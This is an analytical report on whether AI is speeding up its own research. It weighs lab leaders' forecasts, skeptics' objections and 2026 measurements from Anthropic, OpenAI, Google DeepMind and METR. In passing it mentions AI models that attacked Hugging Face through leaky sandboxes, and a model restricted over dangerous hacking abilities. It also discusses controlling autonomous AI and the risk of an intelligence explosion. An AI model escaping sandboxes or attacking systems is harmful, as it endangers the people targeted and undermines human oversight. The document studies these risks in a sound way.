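In his latest forecast, on 7 December 2026, he expected models to beat people at many, if not most, digital knowledge-work tasks, "likely in ’27, but certainly by ’28" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). This was slightly looser than his February forecast for office work. He said that people who worked in AI from 2010 to 2020 lived in "the flat part of the exponential", when capability repeatedly rose tenfold with little effect on the world, and that there had been another three or four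 tenfold improvements since 2020.

That works out to growth of about three to five times a year over six years. Suleyman is therefore describing steady exponential growth that at some point became useful, and he gave no sign that the growth rate was rising. He added that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". By Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, that increase would bring three equal gains in intelligence, one for each tenfold step. Suleyman gave no date, but at the rate DeepMind's researchers estimate for hardware, 3.75 times a year, the increase would take about five years.

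He also said Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the frontier because being at the front costs so much. This may not be entirely a choice, since in November 2025 he had expected his team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. Staying behind also doesn't slow the field down, because a company that is always three months behind the leader is moving as fast as the leader.

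### Where Nadella and Suleyman differ

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September essay by welcoming "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators. But he objected to concentrated power, writing that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", and wanted other countries, industries and universities involved, as Huamani reports. Nadella also tends to judge AI by whether it raises economic growth, while Suleyman talks about what models can do.

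Suleyman agreed with Amodei's aim but objected to how Anthropic designs its models. He thinks giving an AI a human-like character makes it harder to control. In an interview that month, he said an AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would amount to a new species (The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026)). In December, he argued that control would become "much, much more difficult" if a model first asked how it felt about a situation.

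Nadella's and Suleyman's concerns don't conflict, but they would lead to different rules. Nadella's position supports limits on pace, provided that more people help set them. Suleyman's restrictions on personality and autonomy might make AI safer without slowing takeoff, because a tool with no feelings or possessions could still do AI research at full speed.

### Alibaba's third stage

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap to superintelligence at the company's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. He said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would then develop into a superintelligence able to "self-iterate and evolve". *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* calls this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence.

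TechNode (2025) summarises Wu's roadmap as three stages: AI first acquires general intelligence, then acts on people's behalf, and finally improves itself. Wu therefore placed the self-improvement loop in the future, while Zuckerberg had already seen glimpses of it two months earlier. In an account of the roadmap published that November, zhangxinyue (2025) writes that the third stage "remains far in the future".

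Wu said the last stage would need something new because today's AI learns about the world through people, who decide what to record. He gave the example of a car company whose chief executive plans next year's model through endless surveys and meetings. An AI connected directly to raw data from the cars could find improvements nobody had thought to ask about.

This is a plausible account of how AI could go beyond human knowledge, but it suggests that the feedback loop would be slow. Somebody has to build and drive each new car before the AI can learn from it, so physical work limits how fast the AI can learn, much as it does in Hassabis's chemistry example.

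Wu's figures also suggest gradual growth. He put global AI investment at $400 billion over the previous year and more than $4 trillion over the next five, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Investment would have to grow by only about 24% a year for the five-year total to reach $4 trillion. Alibaba Cloud was planning for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year. Wu also said that AI use, measured in tokens, was doubling every two to three months, a 16- to 64-fold increase each year, but this measures demand rather than how capable AI is.

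DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 36Kr, he said that AGI might take two, five or ten years. He compared mathematics and code to Go, describing them as closed systems where answers can be checked and AI might become highly intelligent by teaching itself. Hassabis likewise thinks a self-improvement loop could work in those two fields. Neither Liang nor the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two other leading Chinese labs, are known to have published a forecast of how fast automated research would go.

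On the weekend the American leaders backed a slower pace, Berkowitz wrote that nothing similar was happening in China. Public silence is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and they may be discussing limits in private. But Amodei's plan requires some agreement with China for a slowdown to outlast the American lead, and no head of a major Chinese lab has publicly offered one.

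## Which senior figures reject the intelligence explosion, and why?

Most of the company heads quoted so far expect AI to speed up its own development, and they differ mainly over how much. Several equally well-known people think the idea of an intelligence explosion is mistaken or overblown. Their objections often mix three claims that can be held separately: that AI can't improve itself without people, that it will improve itself only slowly, and that talk of an explosion does harm.

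Hardly any senior figure makes the first claim. *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (Pickering, 2026) defends it on the grounds that people still choose the objectives and check the training data. This fairly describes recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, and Anthropic itself writes that the full version is "not inevitable". But the fact that people are involved today doesn't show that they will always be needed.

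| Person | Background | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Turing Award winner; founded AMI Labs after 12 years at Meta | Language models lack a model of the world, so progress needs new designs and will be gradual |
| François Chollet | Creator of the programming library Keras; co-founder of the ARC Prize | Intelligence depends on its surroundings, and science needs ever more effort to keep the same pace |
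| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member of OpenAI; former head of AI at Tesla | AI continues a long run of automation |
| Ilya Sutskever | Former chief scientist of OpenAI; co-founder of Safe Superintelligence | Bigger models alone are no longer enough, though he still expects superintelligence |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of the chip company Nvidia | Fears are exaggerated |
| Andrew Ng | Founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI | Fears are exaggerated |

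### LeCun's missing world model

LeCun thinks language models handle symbols well but have little ability to predict what their actions will do. He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A system with one can plan by comparing the predicted results of many actions before taking any.

He doubts that developers can get this by training today's models on video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) proposes that AI learn which details to ignore and predict only what remains, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its individual molecules.

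He also argues that text contains too little information. A large training set in 2024 held about 20 trillion bytes, while by his estimate a child's eyes have taken in about 1,000 trillion bytes by the age of four, or 50 times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks these figures and cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is a tenth of his, which would cut the ratio to five. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive. The comparison shows that children learn from a different source than language models do, but not that text is insufficient.

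AI's progress in 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. In April he said an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS". According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he thought researchers might, at the very best, be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for data from video and industrial sensors, and pointed to the absence of household robots and fully self-driving cars.

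Both examples involve physical tasks. They are good evidence that AI won't soon transform plumbing or road haulage, but AI research takes place almost entirely on computers.

### Errors that pile up

In a March 2024 interview, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to doubt that language models could manage long tasks. If each token a model writes has a small, independent probability e of introducing an error it can't recover from, the chance that an answer of n tokens avoids such errors is (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1%, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

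LeCun said that independence was "a very strong assumption", and a later result showed how much his argument depended on it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and has been verified by computer. A model that went irretrievably wrong once every thousand tokens could never have produced it. In practice a model can go back and correct mistakes, and a proof checker rejects the ones it misses.

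LeCun accepts that developers can build systems to rate their own programs and proofs. His formula may still be roughly right where nothing catches the errors, as in a long business plan. But it has failed for mathematics and code, and AI research consists largely of code.

The proof also weakens the claim that language models can only rearrange what people already know, but it doesn't show that they can work without people. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. People still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Hassabis's distinction between solving a problem and posing one still holds, since Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis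 in 1859.

### Can AI find the next architecture?

James Manyika, a Google executive, asked LeCun whether people should give the best AI systems a direction and get out of the way. LeCun said that would make sense only if researchers had already found all the main ideas, and he thinks the field needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs. He expects AI to work like a staff of diligent research assistants for a long time. He said people "will still be their boss" even if the assistants are better at research, just as a professor can supervise a more gifted student.

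The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still considers AI worse than people at almost everything. He argues that AI research is one of the exceptions, because it offers many measures of success that a computer can check, and that its results are general. For example, Google's researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too. So an AI that can't edit a video might still build a successor that can. Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

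A reader, Cindy Wu, raised a version of DeepMind's "Evaluation Problem", objecting that choosing the measure is most of the work. Patel replied that researchers already have a good measure in perplexity, which Pachocki also favours, and suggested others that don't depend on any particular design, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. These tests would help an AI recognise LeCun's breakthrough but not decide where to look for it.

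LeCun also thinks human-level AI is "not going to be an event". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he expected researchers to first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve them. He thought memory, planning and learning from video would each take time, and combining them would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that RSI won't begin at a particular minute. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner. A gradual start doesn't prevent this acceleration. LeCun's estimate of a decade assumed that people would direct the research, and it would shrink if AI could do much of the work. Patel and LeCun disagree mainly about whether AI could do that much, and so far it has contributed much more to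 improving existing designs than to replacing them.

### Sutskever's age of research

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He thought training a larger model on more data was no longer enough, because models that excelled on tests still generalised far worse than people. In his view, progress was now limited by a shortage of new ideas. He still expected superintelligence, and thought a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

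Patel has since found some evidence that progress depends less on deep ideas than this suggests. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public data sets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the gains in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. AI can plausibly take over that kind of work. But the study covers past gains in predicting text, while Sutskever was asking what it would take for a model to learn like a person.

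If Pachocki is right that bigger computers lead to new algorithms, the ideas Sutskever is waiting for may arrive as a by-product of scaling.

Even if Sutskever is right that ideas are scarce, takeoff could still be fast. His objection concerns how to reach superintelligence, and a shortage of ideas could lead to a compute overhang like the one he described in 2017.

### Chollet: a brain is only one part

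Chollet published the best-known essay against the intelligence explosion in November 2017. Replies from the following month quote its title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's website now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which suits the argument better.

Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reprints a summary in which Chollet wrote that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. In his view, most human intelligence is stored outside the skull, in books, tools and institutions, and what a person can achieve is currently limited more by the environment than by the brain. Someone with Einstein's brain in the Stone Age would not have discovered relativity. So an AI that redesigned only its own mind would soon be held back by something else.

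The usual answer to Chollet is that chimpanzees raised in human homes have the same surroundings as children but don't become scientists, so the brain must matter a great deal too. AI also starts with much of what Chollet says a lone brain lacks. It learns from civilisation's writing, uses its software and can work in teams of thousands of copies.

But AI doesn't get the whole environment this way, because chip factories, power stations and laboratories have to exist before it can use them. This part of Chollet's argument is as strong as it was in 2017. Mathematical proofs can't weaken it, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. The argument allows for software to improve very quickly on existing chips, then more slowly once it needs more chips.

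Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. LeCun uses it to argue that no intelligence can be completely general. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply, answers that a superintelligence would have to outperform people only in this universe, so it doesn't matter that it would be helpless in a purely random one. That seems right, because the theorem rules out only a mind that excels at everything imaginable, and Good's argument doesn't require one.

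### More effort for the same progress

Chollet's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that science already improves itself, since each generation's discoveries give the next one better instruments and computers. The number of scientists and the money they spend have also grown exponentially. If self-improvement led to an explosion, scientific progress should have accelerated dramatically long ago. In Chollet's view, it has been roughly linear because each discovery takes more effort than the last. Mind Matters (2018) describes him as expecting the same of AI.

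The two sides agree on the key issue. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who later wrote its reply to Chollet, called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. To see how much depends on the size of those returns, suppose each step in AI capability takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first step takes a year.

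| Effect of each step on the amount of research done per year | Length of the first four steps, in years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 years |
| Rises by half | 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 | 6.5 years |
| Doubles | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 years |
| Triples | 1, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 | 2.4 years |

The third row matches Chollet's picture of science, in which effort doubles and the pace stays the same. Only the last row shows an explosion, because the steps keep getting shorter and even an endless series of them would take three years. Every row has diminishing returns, and as in DeepMind's model of "foom" and "fizzle", they prevent an explosion only if they outweigh what AI adds to research.

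We can't tell from the history of science which row applies to AI. Until recently, a discovery in physics didn't produce more physicists, so effort grew only as fast as societies trained and paid people. An AI company, however, can turn a better model into more research within weeks. Whether progress is linear also depends on the unit. METR's time horizon grows exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings.

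METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is evidence against the first two rows, at least for 2026. But the company's supply of chips and staff was also growing, while the example assumes that AI alone provides the extra research. One doubling also doesn't show what will happen when the easier improvements run out. Diminishing returns remain a good reason to doubt an explosion. AI's success in mathematics shows that models can do difficult work, but it is weak evidence of how much harder the next improvement will be.

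Chollet has revised his opinion of the models more than his argument about returns. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did well on the puzzles he had designed to test whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems, and he called the result a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI. Earlier that year he had said OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted that remark in October 2026, but because he made it before o3, it isn't evidence of what he thinks now. It does show that he regarded AGI as achievable.

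### Karpathy's smooth curve

Karpathy argued from history in an October 2025 interview, also with Patel, that society had been automating work for centuries and that, in a sense, the intelligence explosion had been under way all along. Computers and smartphones changed how people live, but their arrival doesn't show up on a graph of economic output. Each spread slowly and kept growth near its old rate of about 2% a year. He expected AI to do the same, and thought it would take about a decade to make AI agents that could work like employees.

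An economy growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so Karpathy was forecasting much slower growth than even Christiano's slow takeoff, in which output doubles within four years.

Patel objected that growth hasn't always been 2%. It was far lower for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, so it has jumped at least once. Earlier inventions made workers more productive but still needed them, whereas a company could make more AGI by buying more chips. The objection is serious, but it applies only once AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. Until then, the jobs AI can't do will hold growth back, and Karpathy's smooth curve could continue for years.

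His forecast about agents has proved less accurate. In January 2026, three months after dismissing much of the excitement about them, he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming himself to having agents do about 80% of it. This change doesn't refute his view of the economy, since a hospital can't change its tools in a month as a programmer can.

### Does talk of an explosion do harm?

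Yann LeCun is the most outspoken of the senior figures who reject the intelligence explosion. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says Altman and Amodei's warnings are "incredibly destructive for everybody" because they terrify the public and are terrible marketing for AI. He called Amodei "deluded". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, take the opposite view. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September they joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

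The harm LeCun describes isn't evidence about takeoff speed, because a warning can frighten people and still be correct. His own calm depends on takeoff being slow. He blames the Hugging Face attack on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which took engineers decades of small corrections. Engineers had those decades because jet engines didn't design their own successors in a few months, as AI systems could in an intelligence explosion.

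Huang said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and that a godlike AI was nowhere near. In September he said that AGI was already here. These claims are consistent only if he expects no intelligence explosion to follow AGI, or sets a low bar for AGI. He hasn't argued in detail that no explosion would follow, and Legg objected that month that the bar was too low.

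Ng gave the best-known version of the complaint in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is persuasive if takeoff is slow, because gradual settlement would leave generations to notice the crowding. A fast takeoff would be like Mars filling up within months of the first landing, so people would need to plan before anyone left. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records the two men's public argument in 2023 against the proposed six-month pause.

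The economics writer Noah Smith has a milder complaint. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an explosion is near, and he doubts that this is the right question. He has a point about existing dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not improved themselves, and criminals can misuse current AI. But takeoff speed still determines how long people have to deal with such problems before the next models arrive.

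## What do the companies' own figures show about AI speeding up AI research?

How soon the next models arrive depends partly on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published measurements of this. The results range from an eightfold increase to no increase, mostly because the companies measured different things. For example, writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make a company's research eight times as fast.

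### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic thought the 80% figure was conservative, because its method for attributing code to Claude has gaps. But it called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since that figure is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the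 job would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to do it, so it did not save four years of work.

Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of their own speed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls a study in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

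### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, can be written as a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part now goes. If the whole job used to take one day, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p days and the faster part takes p/s days. The speed-up is the old total time divided by the new one.

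| Share of the work AI speeds up | How much faster that share goes | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | Instantaneous | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | Instantaneous | 10 times |

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, they finish the same work only 1.8 times as fast. But Amdahl's law, which gives this figure, assumes that they keep doing the same mix of work. If they did, they would also produce only 1.8 times as much code, and Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much. They must have started using code for more things once it was faster to write, such as building a tool to answer a question they would once have settled by guessing.

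Kwa estimated what this is worth with a standard formula from economics, in which research output is code^β × other work^(1−β), and β is the share of time spent coding. With β at a half and no increase in other work, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8 times the research output per person. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code and researchers use it for things of little value. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from METR's earlier study, the result falls to about two. (Kwa was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.)

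AI research also depends on computing power, so overall progress speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which overall progress depends on researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast with the same number of chips, overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. This could explain how eight times the code is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

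### Can AI choose the next step?

Deciding what to do is the part of the work that AI has sped up least. When given a goal, Claude can do far better than people. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

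In another experiment, Claude agents had to find out how well a weak AI could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

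Anthropic tested judgement more directly using real work sessions from January to March 2026. In these sessions, researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course, showed various Claude models only the session up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

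These were moments when the researcher was known to have made a poor choice. In a footnote, Anthropic reported a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. The models won only about 20% of the time in that test. Together, the results imply that AI would beat researchers in more than half of all moments only if over two thirds of the researchers' moves were poor. The low score in the second test at least suggests that the judge did not automatically favour Claude.

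By September Anthropic was trying to measure the whole process, and it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company released the figure with three proposed ways of measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists these as the share of research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

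Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the research took no time and AI did nothing for the rest, research overall would go 1.35 times as fast. For it to go twice as fast, the other 74% would have to go about 1.5 times as fast, which is plausible when AI also writes most of the code for projects that people lead. The calculation is rough because the law uses a share of the work as it was before AI, and Anthropic measured the work as it is now.

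### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself two targets, to build an AI research intern and then a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had met the first and was making strong progress towards the second. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still expected people to set the priorities and judge the results.

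That definition has no success rate and doesn't limit how much help the system may need, so it is easy to declare the target met. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An intern who needs help with most half-day tasks can still be useful, but not in the way that "a few days" of work suggests. OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents were by then finishing 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that they did so without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference,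 the running of finished models.

OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Kahn described this as more than three days of "research output" for each day people work, but the figure measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time, totalled across all agents running at once. A researcher who left one agent running day and night would reach 3.0, even if the agent accomplished nothing.

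Spending rose just as steeply. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026) points out that the median on OpenAI's chart was still around $150 in early July. He guesses that it jumped because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the new model roughly quadrupled the median researcher's spending within weeks, though the chart doesn't show what the extra spending achieved.

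OpenAI disclosed most of these limits. It reported that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but also that its computing power had grown a lot over that period. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

It also published figures on the effect of restricting its best model, Astra. On 7 August it limited Astra to its more secure research systems because early tests suggested dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase in computing power for those models offset about 85% of the fall. Labs would probably also switch to other models during Amodei's proposed waiting period.

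### No speed-up at Google

Google DeepMind's report of October 2026, by contrast, found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute.

If the other 12% of changes had taken no time, and every change involved the same amount of work, Google's coding would have been only 1.14 times as fast. This underestimates AI's help, because a person who only steers the AI may still finish much sooner. But people are still involved in 88% of changes, so the pace depends on how much of their time each change takes.

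Google's formal safety assessment is consistent with the October report. FutureSearch notes that, according to its model card, Gemini 4 Argon reached neither of Google's two warning thresholds for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it.

### Is Anthropic's progress twice as fast?

Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a warning threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). When every new model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't show whether models are improving faster.

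Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version of the report was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Calling 1.97 "not yet" a doubling is accurate, but a reader of the public version would not have guessed how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

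METR then made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude.

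The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into a single score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR said the 1.4 might be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were relative to its later ones, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

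METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic blacked out METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, close to what Kwa had worked out in July from lines of code.

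METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also found a speedup. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, and a 1.8-fold gain from one model to a later one is large. But the experiment was a small pilot, and its task had a clear numerical goal. Anthropic's data had already shown that AI does best on such tasks.

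The difference between Anthropic and Google could therefore be real or come partly from their indexes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 would be harder to distinguish from steady progress over a single year. Both companies' indexes also rely on tasks with clear answers, so neither shows much about whether AI is getting better at choosing a research direction.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

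Anthropic's staff said in March that they were four times as productive with AI, while the company said that its pace of overall progress had not doubled. Whether both can be true depends on how much faster researchers must work to double that pace, and estimates of this differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Who made the estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
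| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule of thumb | 3.5 times |
| Greenblatt's own guess | about 5 times |
| The AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 times |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 by now |
| Anthropic | about 40 times |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed. Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thinks researchers working 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace, and he doubts that staff were four times as productive.

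Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the number should be well above two. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find more efficient methods. If each contributes half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they must advance three times as fast for the total to double.
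2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work 3², or nine, times as fast to triple the rate of discovery. Cotra allows for 2² = 4 if the assumptions are kinder.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The next ones take more work, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace.

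Her estimate for today was roughly tenfold, and she noted that Anthropic's staff now informally report about twelvefold. The match is weak evidence, since her range is wide and the staff's estimates have the same weaknesses as the March survey. But METR's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's old conversion, in which doubling the pace takes researchers who are 40 times as fast. If that conversion is right and the pace has doubled mainly because of AI, the staff must be underestimating their own gain by a factor of three. The conversion is more likely to have been wrong.

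That matters for forecasts because it means progress can speed up noticeably before AI does almost everything. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. She thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it.

### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

A permanent doubling of the pace of progress only makes the existing exponential trend steeper, while an explosion requires the multiplier itself to keep rising. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, and its pace doubles again after every step that would once have taken a year. The first step takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, and even an endless series of steps would be over within a year. If the multiplier stays at two, ten steps take five years. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as the "naive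 extrapolation" if the acceleration compounds.

Some evidence suggests that the multiplier has been rising. Anthropic put the acceleration well short of two in April and just below two in August, and METR put it at around two in October. The staff's estimates of their own speed rose from four to about twelve over roughly the same period. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But these estimates come from different methods and overlap heavily, so the apparent rise could be partly due to changes in measurement. The 1.9 figure is also a full-year average, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still increasing at the end of the year.

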